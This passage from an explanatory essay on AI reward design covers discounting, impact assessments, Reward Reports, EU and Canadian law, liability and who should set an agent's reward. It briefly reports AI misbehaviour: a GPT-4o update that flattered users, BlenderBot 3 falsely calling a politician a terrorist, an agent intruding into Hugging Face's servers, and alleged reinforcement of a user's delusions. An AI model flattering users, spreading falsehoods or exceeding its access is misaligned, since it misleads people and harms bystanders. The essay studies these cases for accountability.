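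Averages and ordinary ranges can hide very rare disasters. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all 100 residents lose 10,000 units each, and otherwise they lose nothing. Each resident's expected loss is again 10, but a range covering 90 percent of possible outcomes would show no loss at all. The Green Book warns that confidence intervals often miss such tail risks.

### When the loss comes later

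Governments usually give less weight to later costs and benefits, much as an agent's discount factor does with later rewards. The Green Book uses a rate of 3.5 percent a year for the first 30 years. If the users gain 1,800 now and the residents lose 1,000 in 30 years, the loss counts as 356. A loss of about 5,050 would cancel the gain. For effects on health and life, the rate is 1.5 percent, and a loss of about 2,810 would cancel it.

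Freeman and Groom set out where the 3.5 percent comes from:

$$r = \delta + \mu g + L = 0.5\% + 1 \times 2\% + 1\%$$

Here $\delta$ is a preference for having things sooner, $g$ is the expected growth in consumption per person, $\mu$ is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and $L$ allows for the risk of catastrophe. The middle term is a distributional weight between present and future people, which counts later losses for less because later people will probably be richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets $\mu$ at 1.0, although the corresponding exponent between income groups today is 1.3. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both. Neither value of $\mu$ justifies discounting the residents' loss if their street stays poor while the country gets richer.

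Freeman and Groom recommend a rate of 3 percent for most projects over the first 30 years. At that rate, a loss of 1,000 units in 30 years would count as 412. The government has since published a formal response on HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026*, and the November 2026 update of the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* lists changes to the transport discount rate that the department expects to release in December. The 3.5 percent rate may therefore soon be replaced.

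An agent can discount the future far more steeply than any of these rates. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a reward a year away keeps about 2.5 percent of its value. The Treasury's 3.5 percent a year corresponds to a daily factor of about 0.9999. Researchers often choose the agent's factor because it makes training work, without intending a judgment about future people. But a loss that arrives next year will hardly affect what the agent learns, even if the reward includes it.

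Discounting also treats a cost that someone postpones for herself the same as a cost she passes to somebody else. A driver who accepts a repair bill in 30 years gets a shorter commute now in return, while a child who will live on the affected street in 30 years gets nothing in exchange. Freeman and Groom suggest that projects that span generations should also report their costs and benefits undiscounted, year by year, so that people can discuss fairness separately. IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a comment by Britain's professional body for actuaries, says that important questions remain about how to weigh costs and benefits that fall on different generations.

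People who can't yet be identified are easy to leave out, because nobody can ask them what they would accept or send them a payment. To compensate whoever loses 1,000 in 30 years, the users could put 412 into a fund today at a real return of 3 percent. The Kaldor-Hicks test counts the agent as an improvement whether or not anyone sets up the fund. Scanlon's approach works better here because it compares positions, such as that of anyone who lives on the street, instead of named people.

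Weighing gains against losses is harder still when the agent affects who will exist. Over several decades, a system that changes where people live and travel will also change who meets whom and which children are born. Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people whose existence depends on a decision usually can't say that it made them worse off, as long as their lives are worth living. A woman born on the noisy street in 2070 might never have existed without the navigation agent. She therefore doesn't count as a loser under the Pareto test, and there is nobody to compensate. Summing has an advantage here, because a total can still reflect that the people on the street are worse off than the different people who would otherwise have lived there. But summing also has an awkward result, since a simple total can be higher for a huge population whose lives are barely worth living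 than for a smaller one whose members all live well.

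## Impact assessments, records and legal duties

Applying any standard for weighing gains against losses requires finding out who gained, who lost and roughly how much. The navigation agent example specified that 900 users gained 2 units a week each and 100 residents lost 10. A real company would know its users' journey times to the second but might know nothing about the effects on residents. An impact assessment is meant to fill that gap, ideally both before an agent goes into use and while it runs.

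### Assessing the navigation agent

An assessor would start by listing the groups that the reward could affect. The assessor can identify users from the company's accounts and use a map to find residents of the streets that the agent is likely to choose. Other groups take more thought to identify, such as children who cross one of those streets on the way to school, or people on the main road, who will probably have less traffic. The list will still be incomplete, because some harms come from changes that nobody foresaw.

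The assessor also needs a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the agent. Suppose 40 cars an hour used the street before the agent arrived and 100 do now. If traffic on similar streets that the agent avoids rose from 40 to 55 over the same period, the agent probably accounts for about 45 of the 60 extra cars. But if the agent drew ten cars an hour away from those similar streets, their traffic would have reached 65 without it, and its real effect is only 35. If nobody counted cars before the launch, the assessor has to guess the starting figure.

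Disaggregated evaluation measures the outcome for each group separately. The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. IBM's program was right 88 percent of the time overall, but misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and only 0.3 percent of lighter-skinned men. For the navigation agent, the average across all 1,000 people is a gain of 0.8 units, and only the separate results show that the residents lose 10.

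The company can't produce that breakdown from its own records, because they cover only users, however finely it splits them by age, sex or district. Buolamwini and Gebru got around a similar problem by assembling their own dataset of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. An assessor of the navigation agent would likewise need traffic counters, noise meters or a door-to-door survey.

Even a good survey can give imprecise results for small groups. Suppose a survey reaches 64 residents of affected streets across a city, and their losses vary with a standard deviation of 8 units. The estimate of the average loss is then accurate to within about 2 units, with 95 percent confidence. If nine of the 64 have asthma, the estimate for those nine is accurate only to within about 6. The survey would easily detect an average loss of 10, but it could fail to show that people with asthma lose more,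 at 14.

Privacy law also restricts the use of data on health or ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended an exception in July 2026. Companies that make or use AI systems may now process such data to detect certain harmful biases, if no other data would do and they delete it afterwards. For most systems the exception carries no duty to look for bias, and it doesn't help a company that never collected data on the people affected.

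An assessment may change nothing unless the company must act on certain results. The company might promise to revise the reward whenever an update leaves each resident more than 1 unit a week worse off. Ten updates with a loss of 0.9 units each would then leave every resident 9 units a week worse off without breaking the promise. Comparing each version with the street as it was before the agent was introduced would reveal the total loss, provided somebody kept the original measurements.

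Repeating the survey after deployment can give a falsely reassuring result. Suppose that 20 of the 100 residents sleep badly and lose 30 units each, while the other 80 lose 5 each, for a total loss of 1,000. If the 20 move away, the average loss in the next survey will be 5 instead of 10, and the harm will seem to have halved. To avoid this mistake, the assessor would have to keep surveying the original residents, including those who left.

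### BlenderBot 3's Reward Report

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* proposes a document that designers would keep up to date for as long as a system runs. Its main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with feedback from its users. The researchers behind the proposal compiled the report with help from Meta's designers. It has six parts:

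| Part | What it should contain | What it contains for BlenderBot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | Meta AI; training began on 15 June 2022; apparently no single contact |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, and known failures | Keep up a conversation and learn from feedback within safety limits; thumbs up and down; share of unsafe messages |
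| Institutional interface | Whose interests are involved and how they can object | Meta, users, and members of the public who read about the chatbot; no direct recourse beyond feedback on single messages |
| Implementation | How the reward works and where the data come from | Reduce safety risks, using automatic detectors; no retraining schedule |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release | Ratings by paid testers and users, and tests for bias |
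| System maintenance | When to review, what triggers a review, and a log of changes | No schedule, no agreed trigger, and no changes by January 2023 |

Many entries are vague or missing. The part on intent lists several goals and notes that Meta might reinterpret any of them after release. The implementation part describes the reward as reducing safety risk, but thumbs-up votes also appear among the performance measures, so a reader can't tell how much weight popularity gets relative to safety. The space for how Meta measures each component of the reward is blank.

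The evaluation part is more detailed. Paid testers found the largest version knowledgeable roughly 46 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for its predecessor. Once it was public, users gave a thumbs-up to about 4 percent of its messages and flagged about 1 percent as off topic and another 1 percent as nonsensical or inappropriate. More than nine in ten messages received no rating, so the chatbot may have been worse than the number of complaints indicates. Users were more likely than paid testers to give rudeness as their reason for disliking a message, at least with a smaller version, so relying on paid testers could miss some of what offends the public.

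The list of stakeholders barely covers people outside the conversation. In 2022 a researcher at Stanford asked BlenderBot 3 who was a terrorist, and it named Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament. Tiffany Hsu reported this in the New York Times's *What Can You Do When A.I. Lies About You?* (2023). Schaake took no part in the conversation, so she couldn't vote down the answer. The list includes her only as somebody who might read about the chatbot. Users had to agree not to mention personal information such as names, but that rule didn't restrict what the chatbot wrote about other people.

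Developers more commonly publish a model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. In Gilbert and colleagues' comparison, a model card covers recommended uses, test results and known ethical problems. A Reward Report begins before training and also records the objective, the alternatives that the designers rejected, the institutions involved and what would trigger a review. The main difference is that a Reward Report includes a log of changes. Model cards are stronger on differences between groups. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), asked for results broken down by group and by combinations of groups, while a Reward Report mentions such differences mainly as one example of something to monitor.

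The format works better in an invented example, in which California's transport department uses an agent to smooth traffic near a motorway exit by advising driverless cars. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* prints the reward in full:

$$r(t) = v_{\text{des}} - |v_{\text{des}} - v(t)| - \alpha \sum_i \max\big(h_{\max} - h_i(t),\, 0\big)$$

Here $v(t)$ is the speed of the traffic, $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, and $h_i$ is the gap in seconds between car $i$ and the vehicle in front. The penalty applies when the gap is shorter than $h_{\max}$, which is one second, and its weight $\alpha$ is 0.1. The penalty for each car is therefore at most 0.1, so ten cars with no gap at all lower the reward as much as slowing the traffic by one metre per second. Anyone who reads the formula can work this out and see that it has no term for nearby streets.

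The invented log describes what happens to people whom the formula omits. The agent slows diesel vehicles from its first version, but the log lists this as a known failure only in version 0.6, after citizens complain. By then there is a task force on diesel vehicles but still no fix. Residents of the neighbouring city of Emeryville also complain about new traffic, yet Emeryville has no seat of its own when state officials meet with Berkeley and Oakland every six weeks to discuss the system. The example is fairly realistic about what a good record can achieve, which is to make a problem hard to deny. Because it is fiction, it isn't evidence that the format works.

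It is unclear how many organisations have used Reward Reports since 2023. In January 2026 the project's website, also called *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, still carried team biographies from about 2021 and 2022. This weakly suggests that the project is inactive, but companies could be keeping similar records internally. OpenAI's post-mortem on a GPT-4o update contained much of what a Reward Report would, but OpenAI published it only after the update had failed.

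### Europe, Canada and the international standard

Official assessments differ in who must carry them out and in who gets to read them.

| Instrument | Who carries it out | Whether it reaches non-users | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27 of the EU's AI Act | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Yes, if they belong to a group likely to be affected | The supervising authority; public bodies also register a summary |
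| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | Partly, through questions about individuals and communities | The public |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that chooses to | Yes, as affected individuals and societies | Whoever the organisation chooses |

Article 27 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires an organisation to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses certain high-risk systems. The organisation must identify the kinds of people likely to be affected, describe the risks to each and plan what to do if harm occurs. This wording clearly includes non-users. But most private companies have this duty only if they use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance, so it wouldn't apply to a landlord's letter-writing agent, a ride-hailing company or an ordinary social media feed.

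Article 27 also exempts high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic and water supply. The traffic signal that undercounts pedestrians and the agent that drains one village's reservoir would therefore be exempt, even if a public body ran them. Some such systems may not count as high-risk at all, because the European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component in the Omnibus. According to the Omnibus, systems meant solely to improve performance or efficiency don't have a safety function. A program that only shortens queues at a junction might fall outside the high-risk rules, unless its failure would endanger people.

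The Omnibus also postponed the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Fazlioglu adds in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the Omnibus allows more leeway on the Article 27 assessments. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, calls the changes a rollback of safeguards that don't yet apply. ECNL, another campaign group, warns in *AI Omnibus* that developers will probably rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline.

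That worry is reasonable, because a type of system already on the market before the deadline generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly. It isn't obvious whether a new reward would count as a significant change. A company can retrain an agent with different weights without changing anything a customer would notice.

Since 2020, Canada's federal government has required its own assessment when a department wants to automate an administrative decision, such as one on a visa or a benefit. Officials fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score and places the system in one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as more human involvement. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the points available for precautions, the system's risk score drops by 15 percent. That would move a system scoring 55 percent from level III to level II because of precautions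 that the department itself reported. But the results are public, so outsiders can at least challenge the answers.

The people most affected by decisions such as visa rulings are easier to identify than people affected by street noise. A visa applicant doesn't operate the government's software, but the department has her name and address and must send her a decision. Her employer and children may also be affected without being named in the file.

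ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard, gives any organisation guidance on assessing how an AI system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals and societies. Companies seeking certification under a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, must assess such effects, and ISO/IEC 42005 explains how. The guidance is voluntary, and a company can follow it closely without telling the affected people the results.

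### Cost, secrecy and paper compliance

Similar duties have had discouraging results. New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law also requires. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, so a missing audit could mean that an employer broke the law or that the law didn't apply. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

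Voluntary records have gaps too. *What's documented in AI?* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and often left out limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. Neither study measured whether an assessment left anybody better off. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar systems with and without assessments.

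Companies object to the cost, and lawmakers take the objection seriously. The European Union justified the Omnibus partly on the grounds that compliance was more burdensome than it had expected, and it extended some concessions for small firms to mid-sized ones. A door-to-door survey could be a serious expense for a start-up. But a company with five employees can send traffic down a thousand streets, so it would make more sense to scale the duty to the number of people affected than to the size of the company.

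Trade secrecy is a better argument against publishing a reward than against recording it. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required makers of new general-purpose models to document what they want a model to optimise for and to show this to regulators on request. This documentation resembles the core of a Reward Report, except that the public can't read it. A company could publish the list of affected groups and the measured effects while keeping the weights in its reward confidential. Residents would know what had happened to their street, but without the weights they would find it harder to argue for a specific change to the reward.

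An assessment can also be thorough and have no effect on the decision. American environmental assessments, which inspired the algorithmic ones, oblige federal agencies to study a project's effects but not to choose the least harmful option. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court limited even the duty to study, ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that an agency that approved a railway in Utah did not have to examine the oil drilling and refining the railway might encourage elsewhere. The maker of a navigation agent could argue similarly that the drivers are responsible for the noise, although the ruling doesn't govern AI.

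### Suing over a reward

People who have suffered harm can go to court. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish two kinds of liability. Under strict liability, a producer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took every precaution. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care against harm that it could have foreseen. American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a formula from a 1947 case, in which leaving out a precaution is negligent if

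$$B < pL$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $p$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss.

Suppose the residents' losses are accident costs in pounds. Keeping the navigation agent off their street at night would cost the 900 users £1.10 each, or £990 a week, and save the 100 residents £9 each, or £900. Because the precaution costs more than it saves, leaving it out would not be negligent, and the residents would get nothing. Under strict liability, the company would owe them £1,000 a week, so they would actually receive the compensation that is only hypothetical under the Kaldor-Hicks test.

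Gilbert and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to make negligence harder to prove, because an agent changes its behaviour as it learns and its designers can say they didn't foresee the harm. A Reward Report would record what the designers anticipated and which other rewards they considered. It would also help a court divide the blame. If a fleet of driverless cars learns to exploit a neighbourhood's traffic signals, the court could check whether the designers failed to document the risk, the city ignored a warning, or the fleet's managers hid it.

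If a company's written warnings help the people who sue it, the company has a reason to write as little as possible. Courts could ask what a careful designer would have recorded, or lawmakers could make the record compulsory. Otherwise, Reward Reports might penalise the most candid companies.

Harm to a bystander is easiest to prove when it happens at one place and time. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot software killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been reaching for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, and said it would appeal. The case was about the design of the product and its warnings, so nobody had to prove what objective the engineers had given the software.

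In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Because Adams was not the user, the case raises the question of whether a company owes compensation to someone outside the conversation for what its chatbot wrote.

Proof is much harder when the causes are diffuse. Suppose the navigation agent raises the number of severe asthma attacks in a district from 10 to 14 a year. The chance that it caused any particular patient's attack is 4 in 14, or 29 percent. Civil courts commonly require a probability above 50 percent, so all 14 patients could lose their cases, even though the agent caused four of the attacks. If several companies' agents route traffic through the district, each company can also blame the others.

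Some new laws make it easier to claim for harm caused by AI. A California statute that took effect in January 2026 stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This could matter when agents do something nobody told them to do, as in the intrusion into Hugging Face.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who is injured can claim, including a bystander. Courts may presume that a product was defective if its maker withholds relevant evidence, and they can ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. A resident whose house loses value, or a driver who earns less under a new dispatch algorithm,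 would need another legal basis for a claim. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability.

### Antitrust and administrative law

Some harms come from a company's control over a whole setting rather than from one bad decision. Gilbert and colleagues apply antitrust law to these harms, using the hypothetical example of a car company that starts by managing its own fleet and ends up directing traffic across a city. Regulators could treat a fleet above a certain size as a common carrier, which must serve everyone on fair terms. They could also require a public interface between the company and the roads, so that inspectors could check whether its sensors left anyone out. If the company had documented the rewards it rejected, a court could ask whether one of them would have restricted competition less.

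Antitrust enforcement would probably help rival companies and passengers more than third parties. For decades American courts have mostly judged antitrust cases by the effect on consumers, through prices and quality, and the residents of the noisy street aren't consumers of the navigation agent. Some scholars and officials want a broader test that considers private power itself. But breaking up a monopoly might not make the street any quieter, because ten small competing navigation companies could all choose the same street.

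Administrative law offers outsiders more, because public agencies owe duties to people who never asked for their services. An agency generally has to give reasons for a serious decision, and courts can review the decision. Gilbert and colleagues worry that these duties could disappear when an agency buys an AI system. For example, officials who don't understand an agent's reward might follow its advice on which businesses to close in a pandemic, and the supplier might know little about public health.

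The legal scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz have proposed holding some private AI systems to the constitutional limits that bind the American government. A court would ask whether the system does a job that traditionally belongs only to government, whether the state pushed the company to act, or whether the company and the state are closely entangled. A private firm that ran a city's traffic signals might meet one of these tests and might also have to answer public records requests, but a chatbot that a landlord uses to write to a tenant almost certainly would not.

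### Licensing the people who design rewards

Gilbert and colleagues want algorithm designers in safety-critical fields to be certified, as civil engineers are. They would begin by linking Reward Reports to existing checks, such as the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Over time, standard reports for each field would become part of a procedure for certifying systems before and during use.

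In the United States, a civil engineer typically needs a degree, about four years of experience and two examinations before she can put her seal on the plans for a bridge. A state board can revoke her licence. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics requires her to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. For third parties, this duty is the most attractive part of the comparison between engineers and reward designers. A licensed reward designer would have a personal duty to people who aren't her employer's customers, and a reason to refuse an instruction that didn't take them into account.

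The comparison with engineering is weaker on what the signer would check. Engineers broadly agree on how much load a bridge must carry, but there is no comparable figure for how much a chatbot may flatter its users or how many points an agent should lose for making a pedestrian wait. It is also unclear who would sign, since many people contribute to a commercial agent's reward. The person who approves the final weights is probably the best candidate, though she would have to rely on a lot of work she couldn't inspect.

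The council that writes America's engineering licensing exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most programmers didn't need a licence to do their jobs, and many American engineers who design products for manufacturers don't need one either. A licence for reward designers would probably attract little interest too, unless somebody required it. A city that buys a traffic agent could require one in its contract, without waiting for a national law.

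## Arguments over who ought to set the reward

A licensed reward designer would still take instructions from somebody, and neither a licence nor a court judgment settles who that should be. The main candidates are the developer, the user, experts, public authorities and everyone the agent affects. Whoever sets the navigation agent's reward decides how much the losses of the street's 100 residents count against the gains of the 900 drivers.

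### Whether the training method is neutral

Some engineers have left others to decide who should set the reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed learning a reward from a user's feedback, which separates what an agent should achieve from how it learns to achieve it. They set aside the question of whose preferences to use, which they called the "preference payload", despite its "obvious importance". They claimed their approach was agnostic about ethics, the user's preferences and the legal framework, provided that developers could supply enough feedback. They also considered only one agent serving one user.

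Lambert and colleagues quote this claim and don't dispute that the method is neutral. They reply that the organisation building an application must then specify the ethics it used and answer for whose preferences it included and how it weighed them. If the method leaves these choices open, whoever applies it has to make them.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load any values they like later, an idea he calls the "simple thesis". Reinforcement learning maximises a total, much as utilitarianism does, so rights may be harder to build in. Learning the reward from human behaviour doesn't avoid the choice of values, because someone has to decide whose behaviour to learn from and whether to leave out people who behave badly.

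The condition about feedback also matters because a method that could learn equally well from drivers or residents will in practice learn mostly from drivers, who are easier to ask.

### The developer

A company that builds an agent owns it, pays for its training and faces the lawsuits when it does harm. If the company also sets the reward, it has both the power to fix a bad one and a reason to do so. If outsiders set the reward, they and the company's engineers could blame each other for any harm. A developer can also act quickly, as OpenAI did when it began to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users three days after releasing it.

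But owning a thing doesn't include a right to decide what other people must put up with from it. The owner of a lorry can't decide how much noise her neighbours have to accept. A developer also answers mainly to people who can stop buying, sell their shares or sue. The residents can only sue, which rarely works when the harm is spread across many people. A defender of the developer could reply that carmakers and newspapers affect strangers every day without asking them, and that the law intervenes when the harm is serious. That is probably good enough for most products.

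Philosophers disagree about whether principles of justice apply to private companies. Rawls wrote his for the "basic structure" of society, meaning its main institutions. As *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains, some readers limit this structure to institutions that can legally coerce people, which would exclude private companies. Others include any institution whose effects are profound enough. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI increasingly shapes how the basic structure works, and that systems in this role must meet a standard of public justification. On this view, a company that directs a large share of a city's traffic owes residents a justification that a company with 900 users might not.

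### The user

One argument for letting users set the reward is that an agent is supposed to serve their purposes, which they usually know better than the developer does. It also spreads power among many people. Gabriel distinguishes several ways an agent could serve a user. It could follow her literal instructions, do what she intended, act on preferences inferred from her behaviour, do what she would want if she were rational and informed, or do what is good for her. An agent that inferred a gambling addict's preferences from his behaviour could harm him, and one that pursued his interests would avoid this. But even a rational and informed driver may want to use the quiet street, and what is good for her may be bad for the residents.

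The usual reply is to let users direct the agent as long as they don't harm others, a limit on personal liberty that John Stuart Mill proposed in 1859. This limit is hard to apply when many small effects add up to the harm. Each resident loses 10 units a week because of the 900 drivers, or about 0.011 units per driver. If we judge the drivers one at a time, none of them does noticeable harm.

The limit therefore has to cover all the drivers together, and no individual user can set it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly argues that we also have to ask who should write the rules for settling the claims of users and society. It favours principles reached through a fair process of social deliberation. A user is well placed to choose between a fast route and a scenic one, but that doesn't entitle her to decide how much a stranger's sleep counts.

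### Experts and vague values

Traffic engineers and doctors can predict effects that drivers and residents would miss, such as how many asthma attacks the extra cars will cause. People accept this kind of authority elsewhere, as when patients let a doctor set the dose of a medicine. But a doctor who predicts four extra attacks a year has no special knowledge of how many hours of drivers' time would justify them. Experts in ethics disagree, and Gabriel adds that even someone who had found the true moral theory probably couldn't persuade everyone by evidence and reason alone. Building that theory into powerful systems anyway could become a form of domination.

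One reply is to let experts choose the means after somebody else has chosen the goal. In Britain, for example, the government sets an inflation target and a committee of the Bank of England sets the interest rate. A city could likewise decide how much residents' losses count and leave engineers to write the reward. This works if the goal is as clear as an inflation target, but Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that goals such as safety are often vague in a way that mathematics can't resolve.

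They distinguish uncertainty about a standard from the absence of one. A driver new to a country may not know who has right of way, but she can learn the rule. If a city has never agreed on how much traffic a residential street should carry, neither she nor an agent has a rule to learn. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an earlier paper with the same main title, takes three views of such vagueness from the philosopher Ruth Chang. All values may have a place in one ranking that we haven't fully worked out, the relations between them may be fuzzy, or some values may be impossible to compare.

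Chang calls a choice hard when two options are "on a par", meaning that they matter about equally but neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Suppose a council can't say whether shorter journeys or a quiet street would be better. If the two were exactly equal, saving drivers one more second per trip would make shorter journeys the better option. If the council still can't say, they weren't equal. A reward such as

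$$r = \text{minutes saved} - w \times \text{noise}$$

can't represent this. Whatever the value of $w$, the reward ranks one option higher or makes them exactly equal, and in that case the extra second breaks the tie. So nobody can discover $w$ by measuring the council's values more carefully, because choosing $w$ is part of making the decision.

Chang had in mind one person or authority making a choice. Dobbe and colleagues apply her idea to groups with different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political. They want developers to commit publicly to what a system is for, whom it serves and how others can hold them to account, rather than choose on other people's behalf. They also want developers to give people a way to object, and they treat dissent as useful feedback that the design may need to change.

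This convincingly explains why engineers can't calculate the weight. It is less helpful about when the argument should end, which matters because the company needs a value of $w$ before it can train the agent. A political settlement may also favour whichever side has more power.

### Public authority

Legislatures and courts can settle such arguments. A law applies to every company, and in a democracy both drivers and residents can vote for the people who write it. Gabriel notes that critics in the United States already judge parole algorithms by the ideas of fairness behind the country's criminal justice system. He also thinks a democratic process can make principles legitimate, so that they bind people in a way that good arguments alone would not.

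Democracy can still fail the residents. If everyone in a referendum votes in their own interest, the navigation agent wins by 900 votes to 100, no matter how much the residents lose. Gabriel raises other difficulties: a government may be oppressive, decent societies disagree with each other about justice, and one AI system may operate in many countries at once.

Defenders of public authority can point to courts that protect minorities and to treaties for effects that cross borders. Courts could do a lot for the residents of a city street, but much less when the people an agent affects live abroad and have no vote in the country that regulates its developer.

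### Everyone affected

The all-affected principle would give those people a say wherever they live. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini describes it as the view that all and only those affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin examined it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). The principle is hard to apply because we can't know whom a decision will affect until somebody has made it, and the outcome depends partly on who takes part.

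The makers of an agent that books holiday flats could reward it for finding low prices, which would send guests to a cheap district of Lisbon, or quiet surroundings, which would send them to an Alpine village. The guests would bring noise and higher rents to either place. If only the residents of one place voted on the reward, they would choose the one that sends guests to the other.

A vote on who should vote doesn't help, because somebody must first decide who may take part in it. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Arrhenius lists other names for it, including Robert Dahl's "the problem of the unit" and Goodin's problem of "constituting the demos", where the demos is the body of people entitled to decide.

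One solution is to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. Then residents of both the Lisbon district and the village would vote. But the agent could book flats almost anywhere, and its makers could have considered many other rewards. Goodin accepted the implication that virtually everyone in the world should have a say in virtually every decision. That may be a consistent ideal, but no company could set the weights of a booking agent that way. Including only people with, say, at least a 1 percent chance of a serious loss would shorten the list, though people would then argue about the threshold and the risk estimates.

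In 2010, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed giving people influence in proportion to their stakes. This helps people with a lot to lose, but a large group with small stakes can still outweigh them. If a million travellers each have a stake of 0.01 and 100 residents each have a stake of 10, the travellers together have ten times as much influence as the residents.

The all-subjected principle gives a say to those who are subject to a decision, usually the people a law binds. A reward directly governs only the agent, so a strict reading of the principle gives outsiders no say in a company's reward. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh defended a broader version in 2008, in which foreigners count if a state's border controls coerce them. We might extend this to people who can't escape an agent's power, such as a landlady who gets nearly all her bookings through it and has to let her flat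 on its terms. Her downstairs neighbour would still have no say, because noise from the flat affects her but nobody coerces her.

Both principles also seem to give votes to tourists and young children, which most people reject. A third, the affinity principle, gives the decision to people who share national, social or cultural ties, but no such community exists for an agent that books flats in fifty countries. Future residents are another problem because they can't vote. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, argues that at some point democracy has to work as a way of judging what is right, instead of adding up participants' interests.

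Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds both the all-affected and the all-subjected principles unsatisfactory. He argues that we should settle three things together: where a decision applies, who takes part and which issues are on the agenda. This approach suits agents on the open internet, because different bodies can handle different parts of the problem. Lisbon could cap the number of nights that agents may book in each district, a website's owner could decide whether agents may use it, and governments could agree on a few rules for all agents, such as a ban on breaking into computers. Valentini also rejects a single answer for every case, because she thinks democracy serves several values whose importance varies with the circumstances.

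A similar division already exists on a small scale. Since 1994, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone. Programs can ignore the file, and it does nothing for third parties such as the downstairs neighbour. But it illustrates that people can sometimes set limits on an agent without helping to choose its reward. Hugging Face, for example, had no obvious need for a vote on how OpenAI scored its agents, as long as those agents stayed off Hugging Face's servers.

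Dividing the decision would still leave disputes about who handles which part, but it seems the most practical of these proposals because each body would have a task it could finish.

### Principles for people who disagree

Gabriel thinks people can agree on rules for AI without agreeing about morality in general. One person may support protection from violence because she considers human life sacred, and another because it increases welfare. If enough people accept the same principle for their own reasons, nobody has to impose a moral theory on others.

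Gabriel suggests three ways to find such principles. The first is to look for views people already share, such as support for human rights. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid serious abuses, so they give little guidance on where to send traffic. Agreement can also be superficial. Gabriel cites a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed on what those principles meant. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

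The second way is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their position in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would want safe systems and perhaps some human control, and that they might also oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose.

The third is to combine people's views through voting and discussion. Voting alone may not produce a clear winner. Suppose three equally large districts rank the goals for a traffic agent as follows:

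| District | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Speed | Quiet | Low fuel use |
| East | Quiet | Low fuel use | Speed |
| South | Low fuel use | Speed | Quiet |

Two of the three districts prefer speed to quiet, two prefer quiet to low fuel use, and two prefer low fuel use to speed. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. Gabriel accepts that no voting system is perfect but still sees a role for democratic debate in comparing proposals and building support for the better ones.

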